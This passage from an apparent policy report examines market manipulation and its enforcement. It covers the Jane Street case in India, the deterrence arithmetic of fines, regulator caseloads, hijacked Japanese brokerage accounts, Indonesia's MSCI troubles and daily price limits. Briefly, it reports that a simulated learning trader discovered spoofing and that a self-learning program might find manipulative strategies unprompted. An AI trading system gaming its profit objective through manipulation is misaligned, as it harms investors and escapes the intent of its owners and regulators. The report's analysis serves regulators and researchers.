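Software clearly carried out Jane Street's trades. On the morning of 17 January, the firm made 34,343 purchases of Axis Bank shares in just over two hours, between four and five a second, while also trading the other banks and hundreds of options contracts. Trading this fast is common among the firms that profit from Indian derivatives. SEBI found in 2024 that algorithms earned 97 per cent of foreign investors' profits and 96 per cent of the profits of firms trading for their own account.

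In its account of the trades, SEBI does not mention artificial intelligence or machine learning. It refers to the firm's "trading systems" and infers from the repeated pattern that people designed them to reverse the morning's purchases. The order against Patel Wealth Advisors does not mention an algorithm. The reported allegations against Prrsaar and Chaubara do not involve AI, and neither do those in a smaller case from August 2026, in which SEBI alleged gains of ₹3.67 crore from orders in a closing auction, according to Outlook Business.

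A learning program that traded both shares and options might discover the same strategy, as Byrd's simulated trader discovered spoofing. Its owner might be liable under Indian law even without knowing about the manipulation. SEBI cites two rules against Jane Street's trading patterns. One applies to a person who "knowingly" creates a misleading appearance of trading, but the other covers any act that amounts to manipulating a price or a benchmark and does not include the word "knowingly".

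## How regulators detect and punish manipulation, and what limits them

SEBI had the trading orders from the exchange and knew Jane Street had placed them, yet its allegations are still unproved 17 months after the interim order.

A regulator must get through several stages before it can punish anyone. The probability of punishment, p in the manipulator's calculation, is the product of the probabilities of getting through each stage. The figures in this table are invented, and each is conditional on the regulator having succeeded at every earlier stage.

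| Stage | Manipulator at home | Manipulator abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance or a complaint raises an alert | 50% | 50% |
| The regulator obtains the order data | 80% | 80% |
| It identifies the person behind the account | 90% | 15% |
| It proves the offence | 50% | 50% |
| The penalty survives appeal and the offender pays | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of punishment | 14.4% | 1.2% |

If AI raised an alert on every scheme, p would double in both columns, to 28.8 per cent for the domestic manipulator and 2.4 per cent for the foreign one. The foreign manipulator would still be much safer than the domestic one was before. How much AI helps a regulator therefore depends on which stage limits enforcement.

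### Raising the alert

Exchanges and brokers produce many of the alerts, using software that compares each day's prices, volumes and cancelled orders with what is normal for the security. In Britain, firms must report suspicious trades to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Such reports led to fines of about £50,000 each for Bidstack Group's interim finance chief and an associate for insider dealing in the company's shares (CMS, *FCA: Final Notices*, 2026). This source of alerts fails where the brokers are the manipulators, as many seem to have been in Karachi.

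Even good software raises mostly false alarms, because manipulation is rare. Suppose an exchange lists 300 companies and manipulators distort 1 per cent of its closing prices, close to the rate that Comerton-Forde and Putniņš estimated for North America. Over 250 trading days, that is 750 of 75,000 prices. Software that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest raises about 4,400 alerts, of which 15 per cent are real. At two hours each, checking them would occupy more than four people full time. If a better model wrongly flagged only 1 per cent, there would be about 1,400 alerts, nearly half of them real, and one or two people could check them.

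That would save a small regulator a lot, but it is harder to achieve in a thin market because the price of a share that trades a few times a day jumps about for innocent reasons, so normal behaviour is hard to define. A country with few past prosecutions also has few confirmed cases to train a model on.

Regulators in large markets have started to use AI tools. India's finance minister praised SEBI's data and forensics laboratory for using AI models to detect complex manipulation and fraud networks, according to the website TaxGuru. The SEC has a new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics, named after the US government's current term for AI. In *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects the office to spot anomalies earlier and review documents faster, so that firms receive more frequent requests with shorter deadlines.

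In 2025/26, Britain's FCA cut the time it spends on simpler cases in its supervision of firms from up to four hours to about six minutes on average. These cases were not trading alerts. There is not yet good evidence that any of these tools has led to more successful cases against manipulators.

In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) propose a more ambitious system, in which a monitor beside every AI model could restrain the model within milliseconds. Agents run by the regulator would also search anonymised data from many firms for collusive or destabilising patterns. The system, which is only a proposal, would suit firms whose programs misbehave unintentionally, but someone who sets out to manipulate the market would not install the monitor.

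### Finding the orders and the person

After an alert flags a pattern of trading, investigators need every order behind it, including cancelled ones, with times and account codes. If the profit came from a linked contract, they need those records too. South Africa's Financial Sector Conduct Authority (FSCA) is investigating people who allegedly moved share prices to profit from much larger positions in contracts for difference, according to Moonstone's *CFDs and trader misconduct move up FSCA's market-abuse agenda*. A contract for difference is a private agreement, usually with a dealer, that pays the change in a share's price. The exchange's records would show only a small loss on the shares, while the profit would appear in the books of a dealer who may be in another country.

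The account may also be in someone else's name, as in the WAMEX case, where the promoter traded through a Canadian broker. AI can help investigators find accounts that act together, but it also makes it cheaper for promoters to create false identities online.

Most requests for foreign records go through an agreement that the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) drew up in 2002 and well over a hundred regulators have signed. Signatories agree to obtain bank, brokerage and ownership records for one another. A 2016 version adds telephone and internet subscriber records and help with freezing assets, but far fewer regulators have joined it. A regulator that hasn't joined the 2016 version may have to rely on a foreign messaging platform's voluntary cooperation to find out who runs an anonymous channel there.

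The FSCA sent 29 requests to foreign regulators in the year to March 2026, down from 45 the year before, and received 18, up from 10, according to its *Regulatory Actions Report* (2026). It completed 678 investigations that year, so only a small minority can have involved a foreign request. Incoming requests also take up its staff's time.

A regulator may identify a foreign suspect and still be unable to penalise them. The FSCA fined the partners of Viceroy Research R50 million for false or misleading statements about a listed company. None of them lived in South Africa, and the FSCA had sent them its notice electronically. In November 2022 a majority of a tribunal set the fine aside because the common law required someone to deliver the notice to them inside the country. More than three years later, on 15 May 2026, the High Court decided that electronic notice is enough, and Viceroy has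 appealed. Even if the FSCA wins, it may need a foreign court's help to collect the money, because the IOSCO agreement covers evidence but not the collection of fines.

A regulator can suspend trading in a share without knowing who is manipulating it. The SEC (2026) ordered 13 suspensions in the year to September 2026 over suspected manipulation of the securities of Asia-based companies. A suspension can limit further losses, but it punishes nobody, and honest shareholders can't sell while it lasts.

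### Proving the offence

Language models should help investigators search messages and recorded calls for proof of intent faster and in more languages. People who plan a scheme with a chatbot may also leave a written record of their intentions.

A self-learning program leaves a different sort of record, because its owner may have told it only to make money and the reason for each order lies in thousands of learned numbers that change with retraining. The AFM warns that the audit trail can weaken when a model draws on many data sources and its behaviour drifts, even if its code stays the same. EU rules already require algorithmic trading firms to keep records from which they can reconstruct their decisions. The AFM wants these records to include the model's version, its retraining history, every change to its objective and every human intervention. It adds that firms now use language models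 to help with regulatory filings, where a plausible error could corrupt the data supervisors rely on.

If a law punishes misleading effects, a regulator doesn't have to decide whether a trading program had intent. But it must still show how far the trades moved the price, and the method that SEBI, India's securities regulator, used in the Jane Street case, adding up price changes, did not do this well. The effect should be easier to prove in a thin stock, because few other trades could have moved the price. In heavily traded markets, proving it takes specialists whom a small regulator may not have.

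Many inquiries end without a case. In the year to September 2025, the SEC closed 1,095 matters without taking action and filed 303 new standalone cases, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026). If each case came from one matter, about one in five of these matters led to charges.

### The deterrence sum

If trading and deception cost nothing, a manipulator who cares only about average profit will be deterred when p × F exceeds G. F is everything the offender loses when punished, including the confiscated gain. For a gain of $100,000:

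| Chance of punishment | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 50% | $200,000 |
| 14.4% (the manipulator at home) | $694,000 |
| 2% | $5 million |
| 1.2% (the manipulator abroad) | $8.3 million |
| 0.31% | $32 million |

The last row uses Comerton-Forde and Putniņš's estimate that more than 300 distorted closing prices go unpunished for every one that leads to prosecution. That row overstates the penalty needed for a persistent offender, because each prosecuted case covered about 23 distorted prices on average, and repeat offenders have more chances of getting caught.

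A $5 million penalty for a $100,000 scheme would be far above current practice. The SEC obtained $343 million in civil penalties in fiscal 2026, or about $1.5 million for each standalone case, and those cases include frauds much larger than $100,000. In South Africa, the FSCA imposed R361.5 million in market-abuse penalties in 2025/26, of which R358.75 million was against one former executive of the retailer Steinhoff for publishing false accounts. Penalties in the three prohibited-trading cases totalled R2.75 million, or about R917,000 each. A fine of that size outweighs a gain of R100,000 only if the chance of punishment is above 11 per cent.

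Offenders also can't pay more than they have. If a promoter with $300,000 in total gains $100,000 from a scheme, a $5 million fine costs him no more than a $300,000 one, and the chance of punishment has to exceed one in three for the scheme to lose money on average. Prison can add some deterrence, but it usually requires a criminal conviction.

Delay also weakens a penalty. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, a $5 million fine paid five years from now is worth $3.1 million today. With a 2 per cent chance of punishment, the delayed fine would have to be about $8 million to deter as much as an immediate fine of $5 million.

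That calculation assumes manipulation is a yes-or-no decision, but a spoofer can also choose how much to do. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, in *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order Driven Markets* (2020), model a trader who has to sell 9,000 Intel shares in five minutes. The trader can sell immediately at the lower price that waiting buyers have bid, or offer the shares at a higher price and hope someone buys. In Nasdaq data from October 2017, buyers of Intel arrived almost six times as often when waiting bids far outnumbered waiting offers as when the reverse was true. False bids therefore attract buyers to the trader's genuine offers.

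In the simulations, the honest trader sold only a fifth of the shares through waiting offers. A spoofer who faced no penalty sold most of them that way and earned an average of $3,639 more. Some of the false bids traded by accident, and the spoofer resold those shares at a profit. These results assume other traders keep trusting the order book, so they are probably close to an upper limit.

In the model, the trader spoofs less as the expected fine rises, and stops once it passes a certain level. Weak enforcement therefore still reduces spoofing somewhat, an effect missed by checking only whether the expected fine exceeds the gain. If regulators caught 2 per cent of these five-minute sales, a fine of about $182,000 would cancel the average gain from unrestricted spoofing. If they caught one in 10,000, the fine would have to be $36 million.

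### Appeals and delay

Appeals delay the outcome of a case more often than they reduce the chance of punishment. South Africa's Financial Services Tribunal finished 28 challenges to FSCA decisions in 2025/26. It dismissed 16, applicants withdrew six, the FSCA agreed to reconsider its decision in five, and the tribunal overturned only one. These cases cover all of the FSCA's work, not just market abuse.

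Procedural challenges can delay a case before there is any decision to appeal. FSCA investigators searched a municipal pension fund and its administrator in July 2022. Both challenged the warrants and put the seized documents in the custody of a third party while the courts decide, so the investigators have not been able to use them. This is not a manipulation case, but a wealthy trading firm could use the same tactics. If a regulator has only a few lawyers, one such opponent can take up most of their time.

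*Sebi's probes spike, yet turn exhaustive to survive SAT glare* (Ajith, 2025) reports that SEBI, India's market regulator, opened 400 investigations and completed 301 in the year to March 2025, and that it now builds more detailed cases so that they survive the appeal tribunal. With a fixed number of investigators, a more detailed case leaves less time for others. AI could help if it drafts chronologies and sorts evidence reliably, since this work takes many hours but little legal judgement.

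### Four regulators compared

Regulators count their work differently, so the table is only a rough guide to scale.

| Regulator | Period | Caseload |
|---|---|---|
| United States (SEC) | Year to September 2025 | 303 standalone cases filed, 1,095 matters closed without action |
| United Kingdom (FCA) | Year to March 2026 | 127 open investigations, 47 enforcement outcomes |
| India (SEBI) | Year to March 2025 | 400 investigations opened, 301 completed |
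| South Africa (FSCA) | Year to March 2026 | 524 investigations opened, 678 completed |

The British figures come from Linklaters' *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement*. Of South Africa's 678 completed investigations, 515 concerned the law on financial advice. Only 10 concerned prohibited trading practices, 19 insider trading and 9 false statements about listed companies. Market manipulation also made up a small share of the SEC's standalone cases in fiscal 2025, 15 of 303, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Enforcement Under the Current Administration*.

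New York's two main exchanges list roughly 5,500 companies, while Johannesburg's exchange lists fewer than 300. South Africa's three penalties for prohibited trading amount to about one per 100 listed companies, compared with 0.3 per 100 for the SEC's 15 manipulation cases. South Africa's rate is further ahead when measured against turnover, because New York trades hundreds of times as much. Three cases is a small sample, and the American figure leaves out criminal prosecutions and discipline by the industry's own regulator. Still, the comparison doesn't suggest that South Africa punishes fewer manipulators relative to the size of its market. If the three cases are typical, its weakness is more likely to be the size of the fines.

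The SEC has far more money than most regulators. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Plan Lowers SEC Exam Funding, Pitches CFTC Fee Offsets* (2026) reports that the SEC's enforcement division received $694 million in 2025, or about $2.3 million for every standalone case that year, though part of that money paid for the matters it closed.

The SEC's lead has also shrunk a little. The GAO (2026), the US Congress's audit office, reports that about 18 per cent of the SEC's employees left during fiscal 2025. Its total enforcement actions fell from 583 in fiscal 2024 to 348 in fiscal 2026, although its leaders reject case counts as a measure of success, as WilmerHale notes. The proposed fiscal 2027 budget would cut its funding, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Proposed Federal Budget for Fiscal 2027 Would Cut Staff, Funds for SEC, CFTC*.

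Regulators in frontier markets are usually much smaller than any of these four, and some costs don't shrink with the market. Suppose surveillance software and the people to run it cost $1 million a year. That is about $180 per company when spread over 5,500 companies, but $20,000 per company for an exchange with 50, which may be more than the exchange earns from the smallest of them.

AI-enabled fraud takes up investigators' time that could go to market manipulation. The FSCA imposed its largest penalties of 2025/26, more than R2 billion, on the trading firm Banxso and the people behind it over deepfake advertisements and the misuse of clients' money, which was investment fraud rather than price manipulation. New FSCA cases under the financial-advice law rose from 292 in 2023/24 to 419 in 2025/26, while new cases of prohibited trading fell from 14 to seven. There may have been less prohibited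 trading to investigate, but a small authority facing thousands of defrauded savers would have good reason to give market surveillance lower priority.

### Do more money and better rules help?

Howell Jackson and Mark Roe's *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws* (2009) compared regulators' staff and budgets, relative to each country's population and economy, with the development of its stock market. Countries that spent more on enforcement had larger and more active stock markets. Spending explained the differences between countries about as well as disclosure rules did, and better than investors' rights to sue. Earlier research had counted regulators' legal powers instead, and had found little connection with stock market development.

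The direction of causation is uncertain, because a large stock market can pay for a large regulator. The estimate from North American closing prices that links bigger regulatory budgets to less manipulation has a similar problem. Neither study covers a regulator that adds software rather than staff.

Hans Christensen, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz got closer to a causal answer in *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation* (2016). In the 2000s, the European Union tightened its rules on market abuse and company disclosure through two directives that every member state had to put into national law. They did so at different times, mostly because their legislative procedures differed. The researchers could therefore compare liquidity in countries that had just adopted a directive with liquidity in countries that had not yet adopted it.

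Shares became easier to trade after the directives took effect, but the gains were larger in countries that implemented them strictly and already had a record of strong regulation. Common rules therefore widened the gap between countries with strong and weak regulation. A likely reason is that a ban on manipulation makes trading cheaper only if market makers believe someone will enforce it. A regulator with experienced investigators and a reputation can use a new power at once, which a weak regulator cannot do.

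AI surveillance could repeat this pattern. If two regulators bought the same software, the one with better data, more investigators and faster courts would turn more of its alerts into penalties. Large regulators can also build their own tools and hire people to maintain them.

Unlike a directive, software can do some of the work that a weak regulator lacks the staff for. An authority with two analysts gains proportionally more than one with hundreds from being able to screen every trade and read every public message about its listed companies. With such software, a small regulator could find domestic schemes like the Indian tips ring, which used public posts and family accounts. AI will probably narrow the gap between small and large regulators in such cases, but it is more likely to widen it where the manipulator is abroad or the trades come from a self-learning program, because those cases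 depend on foreign cooperation, expert witnesses and courts, which software can't provide.

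## Which economies bear the losses

The $100 million a year that Khwaja and Mian estimated for Karachi was about 1 per cent of that market's value. In the United States, where about $1 trillion of shares can change hands in a day, the same sum is a hundredth of one per cent of a single day's trading. Which market a loss hits harder depends on the measure, and at least four are reasonable:

- the total money that investors lose
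- the loss per dollar of shares traded, which is roughly the risk an investor takes on each trade
- the loss relative to what households own or earn
- the lasting damage to a country's ability to raise capital

### Hijacked accounts in Japan

Early in 2025, clients of Japanese brokers began to find that someone had sold their shares and bought unfamiliar ones, according to *Securities Trading Accounts Compromised; Further Attacks Expected*. Intruders had stolen their login details, largely through fake copies of brokers' websites. Brokers pay out only to the client's own bank account, so a thief usually can't withdraw the money. But he can use the account to buy a small company's shares, which pushes up the price, and then sell shares he already holds in another account. Unlike a stock promoter, he doesn't have to persuade anyone to buy at the inflated price.

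The table uses the Financial Services Agency's *インターネット取引サービスへの不正アクセス・不正取引の発生状況* (2026), which runs to June 2026. It also includes the agency's November update, as reported in FORSMILE's *【証券会社から「パスキーの必須化」「お取引制限」のメールが届いたら】リンクは開かず、ブックマークか公式アプリで確認する* (2026), a post on a Japanese technology blog.

| Period | Break-ins that led to trades | Shares sold (¥ billion) | Shares bought (¥ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
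| January–March 2025 | 1,038 | 18 | 15 |
| April–May 2025 | 5,467 | 278 | 246 |
| June–December 2025 | 3,346 | 99 | 86 |
| January–June 2026 | 747 | 42 | 37 |
| July–October 2026 | 184 | 6 | 3 |

By October 2026 the intruders had sold about ¥442 billion of shares and bought ¥387 billion, or $3.0 billion and $2.7 billion at mid-2025 exchange rates. Some published totals are larger because they combine sales and purchases. For example, the Japan Times reported ¥524 billion for the first five months of 2025, while sales alone in those months were about ¥295 billion according to the official table.

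The regulator points out that neither total is the victims' loss. A victim whose account bought a share at an inflated price still owns the share. If the intruders' purchases typically raised prices by half and prices then fell all the way back, victims lost a third of the ¥387 billion, or about $890 million. If the purchases raised prices by only a ninth, victims lost a tenth, or about $270 million.

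The official figures don't separate fake emails written with AI from the rest. FORSMILE reports a warning from Japan's anti-phishing council that criminals often copy genuine emails, which doesn't require a language model. Thefts fell from 3,027 cases in April 2025 to three in September 2026 as brokers tightened their logins. They rose to 139 in October 2026, after the date by which the Financial Services Agency had asked brokers, in principle, to make phishing-resistant logins compulsory.

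Japan and Karachi rank differently depending on the measure. The next table assumes that Japanese victims lost a third of what the intruders bought and that Tokyo turnover is ¥5 trillion a day. It uses national income instead of household wealth because comparable wealth figures for Pakistan are hard to find.

| | Japan, 2025–26 | Karachi, around 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per year | $480 million | $100 million |
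| Loss per $1,000 of shares traded | 6 cents | $11 |
| Loss as a share of national income | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Japan lost nearly five times as much money as Karachi, but losses per dollar traded were almost 200 times as high in Karachi. The estimates are rough and more than 20 years apart. But even if the Japanese victims had lost every yen the intruders spent, the loss would have been only 17 cents per $1,000 traded there.

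### Thin shares in rich markets

Averages for a whole exchange don't show which shares manipulators chose. Many recent US cases involve small Asian companies that list on Nasdaq with few shares available to trade. In March 2025 the US Department of Justice announced charges against seven people over one such company, China Liberal Education Holdings, and the seizure of $214 million. Prosecutors allege that people posing as investment advisers on social media persuaded victims to buy the shares while the group sold. In September 2025 the department brought charges over Ostin Technology, another Chinese company on Nasdaq, alleging a fraud of more than $110 million.

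These two cases alone involve three times the annual loss in Karachi, and the SEC's 13 trading suspensions involving Asia-based companies suggest there are more cases. Germany's record is similar. If the average loss of at least €1.45 million that Leuz and colleagues estimated applies to all 470 of their campaigns, investors lost about €680 million over 14 years, mostly in little-known shares.

Thinly traded shares in rich countries are attractive to manipulators because their buyers have more money. A promoter's gain depends on how much money followers bring, and a few thousand Americans with $10,000 each can bring tens of millions of dollars. They can also buy within minutes on their phones. A language model can impersonate an adviser in chat groups with many victims at once, so AI should increase promoters' gains most where each persuaded victim brings the most money.

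The companies in these cases are Asian and the exchange is American, but the victims could live anywhere. The amount of money seized measures the sellers' proceeds and is little indication of where the buyers live. Counting the losses as American because the stocks trade on Nasdaq may therefore overstate how much Americans lost.

### Tokens that anyone can buy

Crypto tokens have no home market. Thousands of them trade very little, and a buyer in Lagos can use the same exchange as a buyer in Toronto. Fabre and Challet point to the absence of market surveillance on crypto exchanges and think it reasonable to suppose that spoofing is substantially more common there than in regulated share markets, but their data include no thin tokens.

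For *An Examination of the Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Ecosystem* (2021), Hamrick, Rouhi and colleagues joined groups on the messaging platforms Telegram and Discord and counted more than 4,800 pump-and-dumps announced in about six months of 2018. Prices jumped most in the most obscure coins. These schemes took place years before chatbots could write the announcements.

Nobody has published a breakdown of the victims by country. Chainalysis, which traces crypto payments, placed India, Pakistan, Vietnam, Brazil and Nigeria among the top six countries in its 2025 index of crypto adoption, along with the United States. The index adjusts for income, so it doesn't show that these countries hold most of the money. But a $300 loss is about a day's average income in the United States and roughly two months' in Pakistan. Relative to household wealth, thinly traded crypto tokens are probably the most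 direct way for a manipulator to hurt people in poor countries, even those with hardly any stock market.

### Indonesia and the index provider

A manipulation scheme may cost uninvolved companies more than it costs its victims. The best current example is Indonesia, where the index provider MSCI has questioned whether share prices are genuine.

Funds around the world copy MSCI's indices and buy each share in proportion to its free float. Suppose a company with a billion shares declares that outsiders hold 400 million, but the owner's friends secretly hold 300 million of those. The real float is then 100 million. Index funds that aim to hold 5 per cent of the declared float need 20 million shares, a fifth of those actually available to trade. Their purchases push up the price, and the owner's friends can sell to the funds. Like the hijacked accounts in Japan, the funds buy without judging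 what the share is worth, so savers abroad may lose money to coordinated trading in Jakarta.

The table gives the main events of 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 January | MSCI freezes some index changes for Indonesian shares, citing opaque ownership and possible coordinated trading |
| 18 June | MSCI lowers its rating of Indonesia's information flow to negative |
| 23 June | MSCI acknowledges reforms but warns of a possible downgrade to frontier status |
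| 15–16 October | MSCI proposes "standalone" status instead, and the Jakarta index falls 11.6 per cent in a day |
| 24 November | MSCI denies having softened its position |

The January freeze set off an $80 billion sell-off and the resignations of several senior officials at the financial regulator, according to WongPartnership's *Proposed Indonesian capital market reforms in response to MSCI's interim freeze*. The head of the stock exchange also stepped down, according to Fortune's *Indonesia exchange CEO steps down as MSCI reform pressure mounts* (2026). The authorities promised to double the minimum free float to 15 per cent, and Indonesia now also requires disclosure of holdings above 1 per cent. MSCI (2026) welcomed these steps but wanted to see them work consistently. It raised a related concern about Turkey, where funds with close ties to certain smaller companies appeared to inflate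 the free float.

Standalone markets are outside both the emerging and the frontier indices. MSCI said in October that frontier status would not reflect the depth of Indonesia's problems, according to Hidayat's *MSCI Plans Dumping Indonesia from Global Indexes* (2026). CNA's *Why is Indonesia facing a rare MSCI downgrade and what's at stake?* (2026) reports that only three other markets have faced a drop from emerging to standalone since 1997. Goldman Sachs estimated that Indonesia's full removal could make index funds sell $5.6 billion of shares, according to AsiaOne's *Frail Indonesian markets reel after MSCI shock warning* (2026).

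Indonesia's market was worth about $500 billion, so the one-day fall of 11.6 per cent erased around $60 billion, more than ten times the expected forced selling. Foreign investors had already sold a net $4.88 billion of Indonesian shares in 2026. By late November the index had fallen more than 40 per cent since the January freeze, according to AsiaOne's *MSCI denies softer stance on Indonesia's market status, review ongoing* (2026). MSCI will take comments until 30 April 2027 and decide by 30 June.

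Only part of the fall can be counted as a cost of manipulation. The rating agencies Moody's and Fitch also cut their outlooks for Indonesia's government debt during the year, citing less credible policymaking. If coordinated trading had inflated some prices, part of the fall was a correction, and the losses from it fell on people who had bought at the inflated prices. MSCI's complaints also concern hidden owners and coordinated trading, not AI. Indonesia's case does show how quickly doubt about some prices can spread to all of them. On the day of the October fall, a regulator announced sanctions over alleged manipulation of three firms' shares, but investors sold across the entire market.

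### What distrust does to the cost of capital

A company's cost of equity is the yearly return that investors demand for holding its shares. A standard formula links it to the price:

Price = next year's dividend ÷ (r − g)

Here r is the cost of equity, the return investors demand, and g is the growth rate of the dividend. A share that will pay $6 next year, with dividends growing at 6 per cent, is worth $100 if investors demand a 12 per cent return. If fear of manipulation makes them demand 13 per cent, the share is worth $86, and a company has to sell 17 per cent more shares to raise the same sum. After a 40 per cent fall in price, like the one in Jakarta, it has to sell 67 per cent more shares than before the fall.

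In *The World Price of Insider Trading* (2002), Utpal Bhattacharya and Hazem Daouk tested whether law enforcement changes the return investors require, known as the cost of equity. Of the 103 countries with stock markets, 87 had a law against insider trading, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone under it. After controlling for other influences, they found that the cost of equity did not change when a country passed a law but fell significantly after the first prosecution.

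*When No Law Is Better Than a Good Law* (2009), by the same economists, found that the cost of equity rose in some countries after the government passed a law and did not enforce it. An unenforced ban restrains only people who obey laws anyway, which can leave more profit for those who ignore it.

The evidence concerns insider trading, so it applies to manipulation only indirectly. An insider trades on true information, whereas a manipulator creates a false price, but investors lose to both by trading with someone who knows why the price is wrong. Timing is a bigger weakness, because a government that starts prosecuting insiders may also be opening its market to foreigners or improving its courts in the same years, and the comparison can't fully separate these effects. If the result holds, countries that announce rules against AI-enabled manipulation without enforcing them will gain little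 and may end up worse off.

A higher cost of equity matters more where companies have few other ways to raise money and where foreign investors come and go. The IMF is concerned about volatile capital flows in small, illiquid markets. If a hoax or scandal prompts foreigners to leave such a market, prices move further because few others are trading. The IMF also says that high fixed costs could slow the adoption of AI in emerging economies, so they would benefit less from it than rich ones. Some of the market participants it consulted expected the opposite for certain emerging-market assets, because AI can process information about assets that few people study.

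### What shields poorer countries

A small stock market limits the damage that manipulation can do to an economy. In the United States, listed shares are worth more than twice annual output, so a 1 per cent fall in their value equals over 2 per cent of a year's output. In a country whose listed shares are worth 5 per cent of output, a 1 per cent loss equals only 0.05 per cent of output. Where few people own shares, the owners tend to be among the better off, and most households lose nothing directly.

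Currency controls and limits on foreign access also protect markets, because foreign manipulators who can't convert their gains have little reason to trade there. But the same barriers keep out legitimate foreign investment. For example, MSCI (2023) announced that it would move Nigeria from frontier to standalone status because foreign-exchange shortages had affected access to Nigerian shares since March 2020. Indonesia may be heading for a similar outcome, though Nigeria's reclassification had nothing to do with manipulation.

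Bangladesh used price floors, which stopped shares from trading below set levels. A floor can keep the quoted price of a promoted share from collapsing, but its buyers can't sell because nobody will pay the minimum. MSCI welcomed the removal of the floors in June 2026 and warned that Bangladesh could lose its frontier-market status if it brought them back.

Markets can recover from exclusion, but slowly. MSCI is moving Bulgaria up from standalone to frontier status after trading volumes there improved. It first proposed the change in 2024 and will carry it out in May 2027.

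These protections therefore limit total losses but do little to prevent lasting damage. A country with a tiny, closed market has little to lose this year, but its companies also have little prospect of raising money by selling shares. Countries in the middle, such as Indonesia, India and Turkey, are more exposed because their markets are large enough for many households and foreign funds to take part but still depend on outsiders' trust.

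### Who is left exposed

Pension funds can pass market losses on to people who have never bought a share. Many countries require these funds to keep most of their money at home, where there may be few large companies to invest in. During the 2010s, Asabri, the Indonesian insurance and pension fund for soldiers and police, bought heavily promoted shares in small companies. Indonesia's state auditor later put the loss at 22.8 trillion rupiah, about $1.6 billion.

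That is almost five times the sum in the China Liberal and Ostin cases together, so thin shares in rich markets don't always produce the largest monetary losses. But people inside Asabri took part, and courts convicted them of corruption. AI would have changed little, because the fund's own managers agreed to overpay and didn't need to be deceived.

New investors with trading apps are exposed more directly. At a press conference in May 2025, a reporter suggested that Japan's tax-free savings scheme had drawn in many amateurs who then fell victim to the account thieves (Financial Services Agency, 2025). The official tables don't show how experienced the victims were, so this remains a guess. Ten of Japan's major brokers planned to pay victims some compensation, which moves part of the loss to the brokers' shareholders. Someone who loses the same amount through a small broker in a frontier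 market, or in a token on a foreign exchange, may have nobody to ask for compensation.

Manipulation also hurts companies that had no part in it but want to list their shares. In September 2025 Nasdaq proposed requiring companies that operate mainly in China to raise at least $25 million when they list. The proposal is aimed at very small offerings, which are the easiest to manipulate. Under such a rule, an honest Chinese manufacturer that needed $10 million would have to look for it elsewhere.

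## Safeguards and how well they suit small markets

A safeguard is worth having if it lowers the manipulator's expected profit, G − C − D − pF, by more than it costs honest traders. Small exchanges also have few staff to run safeguards, so they are better suited to rules built into the trading system, which need little attention once set.

### Daily price limits

A daily price limit stops a share from trading more than a set percentage above or below the previous day's close. It caps G for a sudden hoax. In 2000, a fake press release cut Emulex's share price by about 60 per cent in 16 minutes, but under a 10 per cent limit nobody could have sold for less than 90 per cent of the previous close. A limit only delays slow promotion. RRP Semiconductor's share price rose 725-fold, and a 5 per cent daily limit would allow a rise of that size in 135 trading days.

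Price limits can also help a manipulator. *Daily price limits and destructive market behavior* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2019) uses account records from the Shenzhen exchange, where most shares had a 10 per cent limit. Large investors tended to buy on the day a share hit its upper limit and sell the next day. The more they bought on the first day, the more the price fell back in the long run. The study also finds support for a causal link by comparing trading in troubled companies' shares before and after a tighter 5 per cent limit applied to them.

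The trick works because a limit leaves some buyers unsatisfied, so the manipulator can find buyers at a higher price, which is the hardest part. Suppose a share closes at ¥10 and can't trade above ¥11 the next day. A large investor buys until the price reaches ¥11, and everyone who still wants the share has to wait until the following morning. If the price then opens at ¥11.30, the investor sells to the people who were waiting. A share that hits its limit also attracts attention, as the Indian family that ran the 82-stock tips ring knew when the father predicted several limit days in a row.

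Chen and colleagues note in *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* (2017), a summary of their work, that daily price limits are especially popular in emerging markets with many inexperienced investors. In *Why Do Price Limits Exist in Stock Markets?* (2010), Kim and Park found that price limits are more common in countries with more corruption and weaker enforcement. They suggest that regulators adopt the limits to deter manipulation where they can't police it well.

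*Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2015) reports no consensus on whether prices speed up as they near a limit, which economists call the magnet effect, or slow down. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) finds that trading slowed before both upper and lower limits. It also cites a comparison of shares listed in more than one market, in which limits had less influence on the more actively traded shares. Both the benefits and the harm of price limits may therefore be greatest in thinly traded shares.

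Upper and lower price limits may need different settings. *An empirical behavioural order-driven model with price limit rules* (2017) cites a study by Zhang and Zhu that found a magnet effect at the upper limit and a cooling-off effect at the lower one. It also cites simulations by Li and Geng in which the best design let prices rise further than they could fall. Such a design would make limit-up days rarer and less useful for attracting buyers, while still protecting holders from sharp falls caused by false alarms.

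A price limit costs an exchange almost nothing to run, but it stops honest investors from selling at a realistic price when bad news is true.

### Trading halts

A halt stops all trading in a share for a few minutes, or until the company answers a question. In the Emulex case, Nasdaq halted trading, the company denied the story and the shares regained almost all their value the same day. People who sold during the 16 minutes still lost money. A halt lowers G by shortening the time in which a manipulator can trade at the false price.

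The best evidence on automatic halts comes from the United States. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) found that pauses in single shares on Nasdaq broke price trends and helped the market find a new price, but volatility and bid-ask spreads rose afterwards. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused the whole market after a 5 per cent fall and closed it for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The rule closed the market on two of its first four days, and the authorities then dropped it.

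Automatic trading halts designed for large companies work badly for thinly traded shares. Stock A in the earlier example trades $200,000 a day and typically moves 3 per cent a day. If its daily moves follow a bell curve, it will move more than 5 per cent on about one day in ten. On an exchange with 300 such shares, a 5 per cent trigger would cause nearly 30 halts a day, almost all of them unrelated to manipulation.

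A small exchange could instead manually halt trading in a share when an unconfirmed story coincides with a large price move, and call the company about it. One person can do this when few companies are listed. But that person needs protection from pressure, because a halt also stops honest investors from selling, and a company's owners may not want to answer.

### How an auction sets a price

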